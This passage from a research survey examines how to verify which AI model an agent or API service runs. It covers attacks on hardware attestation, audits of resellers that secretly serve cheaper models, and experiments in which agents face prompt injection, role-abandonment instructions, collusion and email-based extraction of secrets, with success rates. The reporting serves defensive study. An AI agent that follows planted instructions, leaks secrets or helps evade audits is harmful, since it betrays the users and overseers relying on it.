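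Researchers have continued to find such attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reported in September on DDRop, which breaks the memory protection of Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP by silently discarding data on its way to memory.

### Attacks by software alone

Manufacturers have a harder time dismissing attacks that need only control of the host's software, because their designs are supposed to withstand a malicious host. Tom's Hardware reports that one such attack, Fabricked, gives the host full access to protected memory and lets it forge attestation reports, with a 100% success rate. It interferes with how an AMD processor routes data during startup.

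Manufacturers can usually repair this kind of flaw. According to SecurityWeek, AMD had offered patches for StackWarp on its server chips since July 2025, about half a year before the disclosure. CISPA, the German research centre that discovered StackWarp, lists five generations of AMD processors as affected. The Hacker News reported two further flaws in AMD chips, Skyfall and Mior, with fixes dated 12 August 2026. But AMD did not plan to give server makers the firmware for complete machines until November and December, so many servers may have stayed exposed for months after the first fixes.

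A patch protects the café owner only if the verifier refuses machines that lack it. The report therefore includes the firmware version, and AMD designed its signing keys so that old firmware can't pass as new. Each chip has a secret root seed. In simplified form, firmware with version number n receives a seed that the chip has derived from the root by hashing it 255 − n times:

- Version 20 receives the root seed after 235 hashes.
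- Version 21 receives it after 234 hashes.

Version 21 can hash its seed once more to get version 20's seed, but version 20 can't work out version 21's because nobody can run a hash backwards. The signing key depends on the seed, so a dishonest host that installs version 20 to exploit an old bug can sign only as version 20, and a careful verifier will reject that signature.

Shen and Qin broke this scheme on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on the security processor through a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021, then recovered the root seed with the BadFuse attack. Anyone with the root seed can compute the key for every version, including versions that AMD has not yet released.

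AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This is a weak answer, because the versioned keys are meant to protect buyers when an attacker controls old, vulnerable firmware. The seed is part of the chip, so updating the firmware doesn't help once someone has copied the seed. The café owner's agent could still use the certificates to identify that generation of processors and refuse their reports.

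### When the operator owns the machine

Intel and AMD assume that whoever controls physical access to the server will not abuse it. This is often reasonable in a large data centre, where a customer who rents a virtual machine never gets near the hardware. But a dealer who keeps a server in the back office has all the physical access that the TEE.fail attack requires. A dishonest dealer could therefore forge an attestation report that looks the same as a genuine one.

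Some industry marketing obscures this limit. Wombatech quotes NVIDIA's claim that its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers". Chuang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in practice, since many applications use the hardware precisely to remove the need to trust the operator.

*πCreds* concludes that extracting an attestation key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". A dishonest owner who extracted the key from one machine could forge reports for any number of unprotected servers, or sell the key to others, until Intel learned of the leak and revoked the certificate.

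The missing piece is evidence of custody, meaning who controls the machine and whether anyone could have tampered with it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares how cloud companies handle it:

- Google's ordinary protected virtual machines produce standard Intel reports with no signature from Google. Someone could run Google's published firmware on a server in a basement and get a report that looks the same. A separate service, Confidential Space, does provide a token signed by Google, but only for certain kinds of software.
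- Microsoft's Azure provides a certificate that links the machine to Azure. But the processor's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software that customers can't fully check.
- Amazon signs the reports for its Nitro system itself. Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so it offers no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access.

Intel has published a format that server owners can use to sign a statement that they control a particular processor. The essay describes the tools as unfinished and reports no known equivalent for AMD. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a machine is where its operator claims. After the attacks, every blockchain network that published a response either already restricted who could run its machines or began to do so, and none would admit a machine based on a valid report alone.

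A custody statement is an ordinary credential, so the buyer again depends on the issuer's word. But a cloud company can easily know which processors are in its own buildings, even though it may not know which model a dealer runs. The chip can then identify the model. A large cloud company also has far more to lose from a forged report than the dealer does.

Custody could also affect the strength of role rules in FIRE, the trust model with four sources of evidence. Suppose the café owner's agent has a rule with a strength of 0.8 for sellers that run the named model. The agent might judge that a report with a cloud company's custody statement has a 95% chance of being true, and a report from the dealer's own server only a 60% chance. Multiplying the rule's strength by these probabilities would reduce it to 0.76 for the first report and 0.48 for the second. The percentages are guesses, since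 nobody has measured how often operators forge reports. The attestation would not change v, the level of honesty that the rule predicts, in either case.

Some operators also have more to gain from forging an attestation than others. A hosting firm that secretly serves a cheap model to thousands of customers could quickly recover the $1,000 cost of the equipment. The dealer has less reason to forge one, because it can run the named model on a genuine chip in a guarded data centre and write a system prompt that tells the agent to describe every boiler as sound.

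## Field audits of whether services run the model they name

A hosting firm that charges for an expensive model can save money by running a cheaper one, since its customers see only text. If firms almost never do this, the café owner's agent gains little by checking which model the sales agent runs. Suppose sellers that run the named model have an average honesty rating of 0.5, and sellers that run the usual cheap substitute have 0.1. If 2% of claims about the model are false, the expected rating for a seller with an unverified claim is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.49, and proof could raise that only to 0.5. If 40% are false, the expected rating is 0.34, so proof is worth much more.

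Several teams have tried to measure how often such claims are false by auditing services that sell access to models through an API, an interface that other programs call over the internet. They did not audit sales agents, but many agents get their model from such a service, so an honest dealer can sign a false statement about its agent because its supplier has misled it.

### Comparing two sets of answers

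Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an auditor can't expect a service's answer to match the named model's word for word and has to compare many answers from each. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model known to be genuine. If the service runs the same model, its answers should resemble the reference copy's answers as closely as answers from a single source resemble each other.

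Suppose the auditor asks for a one-word answer naming the best boiler material. The named model outputs "brass" 80% of the time and "steel" 20% of the time, while a cheaper model outputs each half the time.

- Two answers from the named model agree with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68.
- Two answers from the cheaper model agree with a probability of 0.5.
- One answer from each agrees with a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.5.

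The distance between the models is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. Two identical models would have a distance of 0. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts match. The auditor then shuffles the two sets of answers together many times and recalculates the distance each time to see how large it can get by chance. The service fails if its real distance is larger than nearly all the distances calculated from shuffled answers.

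In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of catching alterations such as compressed weights. Gao and colleagues then used it on four of Meta's Llama models sold by nine companies in the summer of 2024. They tested 31 endpoints, each being one model at one company, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost at most $1.

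Compressed weights, a hidden watermark or a software error can also change a model's answers, so these failures do not prove substitution. Some endpoints, however, were as far from Meta's weights as a different model would have been. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the team shared no results with any of the companies before publication.

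### Audits of resellers

Gao and colleagues mostly tested established companies. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. They started with the code behind papers from two 2024 AI conferences, then searched GitHub for other projects that called the same web addresses. They found 17 such services in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

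Zhang and colleagues tested three of these services between September and December 2025, with eight models at each. They used LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to the closest model in a library of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model named. Two services sold a "GPT-5" that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

Other results are harder to explain as cost cutting. Two of the 11 endpoints sold a "mini" model that matched a full-sized one, which a provider trying to save money has no obvious reason to serve. The two suspect versions of GPT-5 also scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real one on a mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is much smaller than they would expect from a model of GLM-4-9B's size. The match may be wrong, or the services may have sent some questions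 to a better model.

An endpoint can also pass the identity check and still perform badly. All three services sold a Gemini 2.5 Flash that LLMmap identified as genuine, but it answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, against 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut back the reasoning the model does before it answers. A credential with the correct model name would not have revealed the lower accuracy.

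Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten commercial gateways, which offer models from several developers through one account. They trained software to recognise each model from features such as the length of its reasoning steps. It identified 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5. Of the nine gateways that sold GPT-5, five had at least 89% of their answers identified as GPT-5, and the other four had between 13% and 71%.

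*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used questions about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge to check which model an endpoint was running. A model often gives the same wrong answer to such a question every time, while other models give different answers. Of 28 endpoints tested at six resellers, seven failed. Six of the seven were supposed to serve Claude models, and none of the GPT-5.4 endpoints failed.

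| Audit | Services tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Nine companies that host open models | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three unofficial resellers | 11 of 24 endpoints matched another model |
| Lin, Wan and colleagues | Ten gateways, nine of which sold GPT-5 | At four of the nine, software recognised 71% of answers or fewer as GPT-5 |
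| Fang and colleagues | Six resellers | 7 of 28 endpoints differed from the official service |

The audits give conflicting evidence on whether paying more helps. Zhang and colleagues found no link between a shadow API's price and its loss of accuracy, but they compared only 24 endpoints. Fang and colleagues looked at seven resellers that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and higher price. Five failed at the low price and only one failed at the higher price.

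### Honest services that fail the test

These counts probably overstate cheating, because honest providers also change how a model answers. They may add a system prompt or choose a different temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are.

Fang and colleagues tried several tests on endpoints they knew to be genuine, with ordinary changes of this kind. LLMmap wrongly rejected 19 of 30 and the test by Gao and colleagues rejected 29 of 30, while their own method rejected none. Researchers promoting a new method have an interest in showing that older ones do badly, but LLMmap also rejected 5 of 16 genuine endpoints in a simpler comparison, a false-alarm rate of 31%. Zhang and colleagues had measured its rate at 3%, using three genuine endpoints that they set up themselves.

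This difference affects how to interpret the shadow API result. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints would fail by mistake. At 31%, seven or eight would fail even if every reseller were honest, so most of the 11 failures could be false alarms. The audits give buyers reason to doubt an unofficial reseller's claim about its model, but they can't supply a reliable percentage for a trust formula.

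Genuine copies of a model also differ. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared providers that served the same open model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. They attribute the differences to compression and to the low-level software that does the arithmetic. A role rule for sellers that run a named model therefore covers several variants, and some may behave worse than others.

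### When only some requests go to a cheaper model

A dishonest provider can replace the model for only some requests. If the provider in the boiler example sends 10% of requests to the cheaper model, the share of "brass" answers falls from 80% to 77%. The distance from the named model is then 0.0018, compared with 0.18 when every request is switched. Because the distance depends on the square of the gap, switching a tenth as many requests makes it a hundredth as large, and an auditor would need roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution.

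Cai and colleagues saw this effect when they mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the original. When the compressed model supplied only 20% of the answers, the test by Gao and colleagues detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

Detection is much easier if the cheaper model sometimes gives an answer that the named model almost never gives. If half of the cheaper model's answers have such a feature and the provider uses that model for 10% of requests, the feature appears in 5% of answers, and 60 requests have a 95% chance of revealing it at least once. To elicit such features, Zhang, Zhang and Qin ask for random digits, because each model produces its own pattern of digits in response. For a typical pair of commercial models, they needed about 64 requests to detect a substitution rate of 5%, and about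 eight to detect a rate of 40%. Closely related models were much harder to separate.

*API-TAIL* (2026) handles both honest variation and partial substitution. The auditor runs the named model to calculate how unlikely it would be to produce each of the service's answers. A different temperature makes the whole batch more or less likely, so the auditor finds the temperature that best fits the batch and corrects for it. The auditor then counts the answers that are still very unlikely, which probably didn't come from the named model.

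With 200 requests and a 10% substitution rate, this method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 7% at each of 26 honest endpoints. Two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, detected no substitution when the researchers adjusted them to tolerate the same honest variation. An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. But in one setting the method never detected that the provider was serving the previous release of the same model. It also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

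### What an audit leaves open about one answer

An audit estimates how a service behaved over hundreds of requests, but the café owner relies on a single answer about a boiler. Most audits would miss a provider that substitutes a cheaper model 5% of the time. With such a provider, the answer about the boiler would have a 5% chance of coming from the cheaper model, and the audit would not show whether it did.

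The provider may not choose at random either. It could use the cheaper model for long conversations, which cost the most to serve, or for customers who seem unlikely to notice. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A provider could also switch models the day after an audit. Fang and colleagues write new questions for each model partly to make their audits harder to recognise, but even an undetected audit shows only which model was running at the time. AgentDID's check of the model has the same weakness.

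### Auditing through reasoning summaries

A method published in October 2026 can check individual responses, but it needs the provider's help. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and the provider shows the user a short summary of that reasoning. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, hide a signal in the summary:

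1. The auditor uses a secret key to choose a list of words for each model.
2. It trains an adapter, a small addition to the model's weights that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries.
3. The provider switches on the adapter when it generates a summary.
4. The auditor counts the listed words in the summary and compares the count with those from genuine summaries.

The score is the number of listed words in a summary minus the average for genuine summaries of that length, divided by the standard deviation for those genuine summaries. If genuine summaries contain 60 listed words on average, with a standard deviation of 6, a summary with 42 listed words has a score of −3 and probably came from another model.

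The design assumes that users trust the auditor and that the auditor has had access to every model on its list. The provider must also use the adapter without being able to copy it or learn the key. Light editing of the summary has little effect on the signal, but a complete rewrite by another model can weaken it.

A more serious limit is that the method checks only the summary. If the provider generates summaries separately, it could use the named model for a 100-word summary and a cheaper model for the long answer the customer is paying for. Zhang, Sun and colleagues accept that linking the summary to the answer requires something more, such as hardware attestation.

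### Evidence attached to an answer

There are other ways to get evidence about particular answers without special hardware. They differ mainly in how much the provider has to do.

| Method | What it proves | Cost | What the provider must agree to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record (AEX) | That the signer linked this answer to this request | Some hashing and a signature for each answer | Sign its answers and publish its key |
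| Execution trace (VET) | Which server sent the answer | Usually less than three times an ordinary call | Nothing, though the agent's host must produce the proof |
| Re-running a sample | Whether the sampled answers fit the named model | One extra run for each sampled request | Keep records and disclose its settings |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That particular weights produced the answer | Very high for large models | Commit to its weights and generate the proofs |

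*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a signed record that a service can add to its normal responses. The service hashes the customer's request, along with a fresh random number if the customer supplies one. It also hashes its own answer, then signs the two hashes together. When an answer arrives in pieces, each new hash also covers the previous one, so the customer can detect a missing or reordered piece. A gateway that legitimately changes a request or an answer can add its own signed receipt for the change.

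Guan states that the signed record does not prove which weights the service used or whether it added a hidden prompt. A dishonest service can sign a cheap model's answer as readily as an answer from the model it names. The record is more useful when the developer signs it and a reseller passes it on. If the signed response includes the model's name, the reseller can't present another model's answer as the developer's. The customer then relies on the developer's honesty instead of the reseller's. The record is also evidence in a later dispute, because the service can't deny what its agent wrote.

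VET, the framework by Grigor and colleagues, is useful when the model's provider won't sign anything, because its notary-confirmed transcripts don't require any change to the provider's systems. The effort needed to produce a proof depends on the length of the transcript rather than the size of the model. But the transcript doesn't identify the model on the server.

Someone with a genuine copy of the model can check an answer by running the same request again. An auditor can do this for a random sample of requests, provided the service has committed to all its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will pick. If the service substitutes a cheaper model for 10% of requests and the auditor re-runs 30 of them, the chance of sampling at least one substitute is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%.

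Recognising the substitute is harder. Cai and colleagues tested two open models with 100 prompts, comparing answers from commercial services with those from their own copies. The answers never matched exactly, even when the models always chose the likeliest next word, which removes the deliberate randomness. They suspect the cause is small differences in how processors and software carry out the arithmetic.

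A better comparison uses the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which differ only slightly between genuine copies of the same model. Many services reveal few or none of these probabilities. The auditor also needs the system prompt and settings used for each request. For a closed model, only the developer or an auditor the developer trusts can re-run the requests.

Sampling can still deter cheating. Suppose an auditor re-runs one request in 100, which adds about 1% to the computing, and always recognises a substituted model. A provider that saves one cent by substituting a model for one answer has a 1% chance of being caught, so any penalty above $1 makes cheating unprofitable on average. If the auditor recognises only half of the substitutes, the penalty has to exceed $2.

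A zero-knowledge proof of inference would give the café owner the strongest evidence about a single answer. The provider first publishes a hash-like commitment to its weights. For each answer, it then proves that those weights produced the output from the given input. The owner still needs the developer to confirm that the commitment matches the named model.

The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proofs. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image-recognition model far smaller than today's language models. Methods have improved since, but in 2026 Baser and colleagues still described existing proofs as too slow for large language models. A provider could avoid most of the computation by committing to all its answers and proving only a few that an auditor picks later. The answer about the café owner's boiler would then probably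 go unproved.

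## Controlled experiments with credential checks between agents

Even if the café owner's agent could get reliable proof of which model produced each answer, it would still need evidence that agents come to less harm when they ask for such proof. Several teams looked for that evidence in 2026 by attacking simulated groups of agents with and without credential checks. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments.

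### Fourteen attacks on a simulated federation

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations whose agents do the work of university offices. Each organisation has agents for admissions, financial aid, student records and advising, plus a liaison agent that deals with other organisations. The organisation issues certificates to its own agents and gives its partners the public key for checking them.

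Nguyen and Husain wrote 14 attack cases involving two of the eight organisations. In one case, an outsider with no account asks for a student's grades. In another, someone silently replaces the model behind the student records agent. They gave each case five wordings and ran every wording three times on each of five models, for 75 trials per case. Five judge models read each transcript and decided by majority vote whether the agents had stopped the attack.

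After a round with no protection, Nguyen and Husain added four checks one at a time:

1. The identity check refuses any request that the sender hasn't signed with a private key.
2. The trust check requires a current certificate from a member organisation, which may vouch only for its own agents. It also refuses organisations that the others have revoked.
3. The attestation check compares an agent's model, its web search tool and the hash of its system prompt with the approved versions.
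4. The permission check applies rules each time an agent reads or writes data. It refuses changes requested by another organisation, repeats of a completed transaction, and bulk exports of financial aid records.

This table gives the percentage of trials in which the agents stopped each attack.

| Attack | No checks | + Identity | + Trust | + Attestation | + Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
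| Outsider without an account | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stolen or forged certificate | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expired certificate | 54 | 54 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Certificate from the wrong organisation | 75 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37 | 37 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Replaced model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Tampered tool | 79 | 77 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Tampered system prompt | 27 | 27 | 27 | 100 | 100 |
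| Repeated transaction | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
| Unauthorised order to a partner | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Agent told to abandon its role | 44 | 61 | 68 | 69 | 67 |
| Malicious member of staff | 96 | 87 | 84 | 77 | 81 |
| Prompt injection | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Collusion between offices | 31 | 21 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| Average | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

The checks hardly affected normal work. Agents completed 82 of 90 harmless tasks without the checks and 83 of 90 with them. All the checks together took about 174 microseconds per request.

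### Which attacks got through

The first eight attacks in the table change who is making a request or what is running, for example by forging a certificate or swapping a model. Without checks, the agents stopped these attacks 43% of the time on average, and with all the checks they stopped every one. However, the trust check can refuse a compromised partner only after somebody has noticed the compromise and revoked the partner.

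The last four attacks work through genuine agents that run their approved model and prompt. The agents stopped 56% of these attacks without any checks and 58% with every check enabled. In the collusion case, one request combines private data from two offices, which looks exactly like a legitimate task that needs both. No rule could block it without also blocking legitimate tasks, so the system only flags it in a signed log for someone to review.

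The repeated transaction and the unauthorised order fall in between. Three rounds of credential checks made no difference to them, but the permission rules raised the average from 15% to 73%. The rule against outside changes does depend on knowing which organisation sent a request, so it builds on the earlier checks. It works only if the agent uses the tool for writing to a database, which is one reason some attacks still succeeded.

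Two attacks that put hostile instructions in front of the model show how narrow the protection is. When the attacker added the instructions to the system prompt, the hash changed and the attestation check caught every attempt. When the attacker hid them in an adviser's notes that the agent read during its work, no hash changed and the check did not lower the success rate. Resistance to these hidden instructions depended on the model. Two of the five models never resisted them, while another resisted 93% of the time. A credential that names the model could therefore help a buyer who knows that model's record, even though checking the credential doesn't stop the attack.

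In the trials that replaced the model, the replacement was always GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did the job it was given. The rise from 0% to 100% therefore measures how often the check detected the swap, and the trials don't show that the swap would have hurt anyone.

None of the 14 cases covers an operator that approves a dishonest prompt for its own agent, which is the danger the café owner faces. The dealer's prompt would match the approved hash because the dealer chose both.

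### How much the figures can bear

The overall rise from 43% to 84% depends on which attacks Nguyen and Husain chose, because the average counts every case equally. If nine out of ten real attacks were prompt injections and the tenth replaced a model, the same results would give a rise from 46% to 57%. They also inferred nine of the values in the table. For the expired certificate, the certificate from the wrong organisation and the tampered prompt, they ran only the unprotected round and the round with the check that should stop the attack. On the 11 cases they ran in every round, the average rose from 40% to 80%, so the inferred values made little difference.

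Some results moved by 10 to 25 points for no apparent reason. For example, the agents' success rate at stopping attacks by malicious staff fell from 96% to 81%, although no check should make an agent more obedient to such staff. Nguyen and Husain treat swings of this size as noise. Some models also returned empty replies in the first two rounds, and the judges may have scored them. Four of the five judges were also models under test, though the judges agreed on 96% of their votes. These problems make small differences meaningless, but they can't explain a jump from 0% to 100%.

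Four of the five models were small models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models might refuse more of the attacks, so the results without checks may no longer hold. The perfect scores with checks should hold better, because ordinary code makes those decisions before the model sees the request.

However, the simulation tests that code under easy conditions. All eight organisations run in a single process on one computer, and attestation consists of comparing values inside that process. No chip signs a report, and no dishonest host tries to forge one. Each organisation also checks its own agent, the one about to answer, rather than the agent that sent the request. In the espresso case, the dealer would be checking its own sales agent, which protects the dealer against intruders but gives the café owner nothing to verify.

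Nguyen and Husain have released a software package that does check the other side. An organisation's certificate authority records an agent's approved model, tools and prompt in a signed token. With each request, the agent sends a signed report of what it is running, and the receiver compares the report with the token. But the report comes from the sender's host, so a dealer that controls the host can report one prompt and run another. The experiment didn't test this package.

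*OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a shared network of agents, describes a similar experiment in more modest terms. When its developers removed the check on registration credentials, the system accepted invalid test credentials, and when they restored the check, it rejected them. They call this evidence that the mechanism works in isolation, not a general proof of security. Most of the perfect scores in the ATI table also show only that a mechanism works in isolation.

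Many current systems would fail even the identity check. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) examined recorded runs of systems that recognise an agent only by its place in a workflow. If a step fails and the system retries it, any program that answers from the same place passes for the original agent. The study found this weakness in 77 runs, 52.4% of its sample.

### Tying a certificate to an agent's tools

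An ordinary certificate stays valid when an operator gives its agent a new tool. A dealer could register a sales agent that only answers questions, then connect it to a payment service, and buyers would see the same certificate. Agent cards list an agent's skills, but they don't solve this because operators write the lists themselves. *A2ABreak* (2026), a study of the A2A protocol for messages between agents, proposes a signed attestation for each skill.

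Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, makes the certificate depend on the tools:

1. The issuer lists each tool's name, version and permissions, along with a hash of its code.
2. It hashes the whole list and puts the result in the agent's certificate, next to the name of the model.
3. When the agent asks for access to something, a verifier rebuilds the list from the tools the agent has now and hashes it again.
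4. If the two hashes differ, the verifier refuses access until a person or organisation approves the new set of tools.

The agent's conversations aren't on the list, so ordinary use doesn't invalidate the certificate. For a closed-source tool, however, the hash covers only the public description, so the provider could change the code and the certificate would still match.

Zhou, who works for Genupixel Technology, tested the method on a research assistant made up of five agents that use Claude models. The seven live attacks included adding a tool, altering a tool's code, switching to another model and editing the log. The method detected all seven, while ordinary activity logs and OAuth, which checks an agent's permission to use a service, detected none. The method raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.3%. The checks added about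 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute.

OAuth cannot detect a new tool or a different model, so it was bound to miss those attacks, and the comparison with it is less impressive than it looks. Zhou tested nine further attacks only with small automated checks of the code. The system's log can help an investigator find where hidden instructions entered, but it doesn't stop the agent from following them.

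In one live attack, the certificate named Claude Sonnet 4, but the agent used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system caught this by comparing the names. In another, the name was right, but the agent returned text that an attacker had written. The system caught this by rerunning the named model on the same input and comparing the two texts character by character. The test required a match of 85%, and the texts had nothing in common.

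That threshold would also reject honest answers. Zhou found that repeated answers to the same prompt matched by an average of only 82.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. The threshold therefore has to vary with the model and the task.

### Certificates as part of a larger package

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) tests attacks against the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Under MCP, a tool server can claim any capability, and the agent can't verify the claim. Of 847 attacks on three models from 2024, 52.8% succeeded. With AttestMCP, the paper's extension to the protocol, the success rate fell to 12.4%.

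The extension includes signed certificates of what each server may do, but it also authenticates messages, labels their origin and asks the user before data moves between servers. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these measures. The success rate of attacks that spread from one server to another fell from 61.3% to 8.7%. In a separate measurement, strict isolation of the servers also gave 8.7%, so the certificates may have contributed little to that result. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the remaining successes to hidden instructions in content that genuine servers had retrieved, the same kind of attack that Nguyen and Husain's checks had no effect on.

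*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) reports a narrower test, of a check that admits only tools listed in a signed document. A language model invented names that might slip past the check, which rejected all of them, including more than 12,000 in a single category. The paper also notes that public MCP servers don't publish such documents today, so an agent that required one would have no public tools to use.

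### When a model reads the credential

In all these systems, code checks the credential and refuses requests that fail. The café owner's agent might instead pass "verified: runs model M" to its own model as text to interpret, which can go badly.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that delegate work to four sub-agents. One sub-agent had a private instruction to do something risky, such as follow an attacker's instructions, and the other three served the user. The main agent could see a label for each sub-agent's model. When Mao and colleagues swapped the labels showing which sub-agents belonged to the main agent's own model family, the main agent obtained the risky sub-agent's advice in 74.6% of tasks, up from 25.9%.

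False labels caused that change, so attestation looks like the obvious remedy. Mao and colleagues tried it by proving each sub-agent's true model to the main agent, Minimax-M3, in three different software environments. The average harm at the end of a task, on a scale from 0 to 100, went up in all three:

| Software environment | Usual labels | Attested labels | Hidden labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
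| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 |

Mao and colleagues explain that attestation made the label more credible, but the danger lay in the sub-agent's instructions. This closely resembles the case of the dealer with a genuine model and a dishonest prompt. The increase in OpenClaw is tiny, and a single main agent is a weak basis for generalising. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 safety and performance scores across the three environments, while attestation improved 11. Hiding them reduced final harm only in OpenClaw. The experiment gives no reason to expect that a model credential helps an agent choose better sub-agents, and some reason to fear that it leads to worse choices.

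Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, found a similar problem when an agent chose between two software packages. The publisher of the worse package had falsely stated in its description that the other package was no longer under development. The agent picked the worse package in all 72 trials. When a valid signature showed who had published it, the agent still picked that package in 69. In half of its replies, the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

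The effect of the false sentence varied widely between models. In a version where the agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 never installed the attacker's package, while Claude Opus 5 installed it in 43 of 72 trials.

A recognised name can have a similar effect without any signature. *ClawSafety* (2026) planted secret codes in an agent's workspace and sent it emails designed to extract them. The agent leaked all 40 codes when the emails came from colleagues it knew by name, and 19 when job titles replaced the names.

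Louck and colleagues then used the publisher's identity to filter descriptions. A second model looked for statements about a competitor, and code checked whether the publisher had any authority to make them. If it had none, the system removed the sentence and the agent chose again. This stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. Simply telling the agent who had written each description had no effect. The identity credential was useful because the system acted on it before the agent chose. The method wouldn't protect the café owner from a lie about the boiler, though, since a dealer is entitled to describe its own machine.

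### From a credential to a choice of partner

These experiments measure whether a check blocks an attack or whether a label misleads a model. A buyer with a trust model like FIRE would instead use a credential as one input to a score that helps it choose between sellers. No experiment found so far tests that whole process, from credentials to a trust score to the choice of a partner. FIRE's simulations tested signed ratings but left out rules about credentials.

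Other studies cover parts of the path. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language-model agents negotiate with each other repeatedly, and software works out how far each should trust the others:

trust = (good events + 1) / (good events + bad events + 2)

Every partner starts with a score of 0.5, and only its conduct changes that score. Three good events and one bad one raise it to 4/6, or 0.67. An experimenter could add credentials by counting a credential as, say, two good events, so its holder would start at 0.75. After ten bad events the holder's score would be 0.21, compared with 0.08 for a partner without a credential. The credential's influence would keep shrinking as evidence accumulated, whereas a role rule in FIRE regains influence whenever trading stops.

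*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had agents choose between Amazon sellers based on price, delivery time and customer ratings. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time by default and 70% of the time when told to put price first. An experimenter could add a signed claim about each seller's model to the same offers and test whether the agents' choices change.

There are many proposals to test. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes replacing a single reputation score with a collection of signed credentials from other agents, each for a particular ability. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) uses an economic model to predict that proof of a seller's pricing rules will matter most when the seller knows much more than the buyer. The sale of a used espresso machine is a good example of such a case.

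A direct test could use a simulated market in which some sellers lie about their goods. The experimenter would randomly choose which buyers see the sellers' credentials, then record whom each buyer chooses and how much they lose. Some of the lying sellers would need to have genuine credentials for a well-regarded model and be prompted to hide defects. Otherwise the experimenter would be assuming that only honest sellers can get credentials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of bad purchases from 30% to 25%, the experimenter would need about 1,250 purchases in each group.

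## Evaluations of how far a model's identity predicts its behaviour

A rule such as "this seller runs model M, so expect honesty v" is only as reliable as model M's identity is at predicting its behaviour. Since 2025, developers and government researchers have tested how well identity predicts behaviour by giving models chances to misbehave and counting how often they do. The rule is useful to the café owner's agent if different models behave differently and each model behaves much the same way whoever runs it.

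### What a model's name is worth in one deal

Suppose half of all sales agents run model A and half run model B. Agents that run A break a rule, such as "disclose known defects", in 5% of sales, and agents that run B break it in 25%. A buyer that doesn't know which model an agent runs should expect a 15% chance of a breach, while one that does know should expect 5% for A or 25% for B.

To see how much uncertainty remains, count each breach as 1 and each honest sale as 0, and calculate the variance, which measures how widely outcomes spread around their average:

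- Across all sales, the variance is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275.
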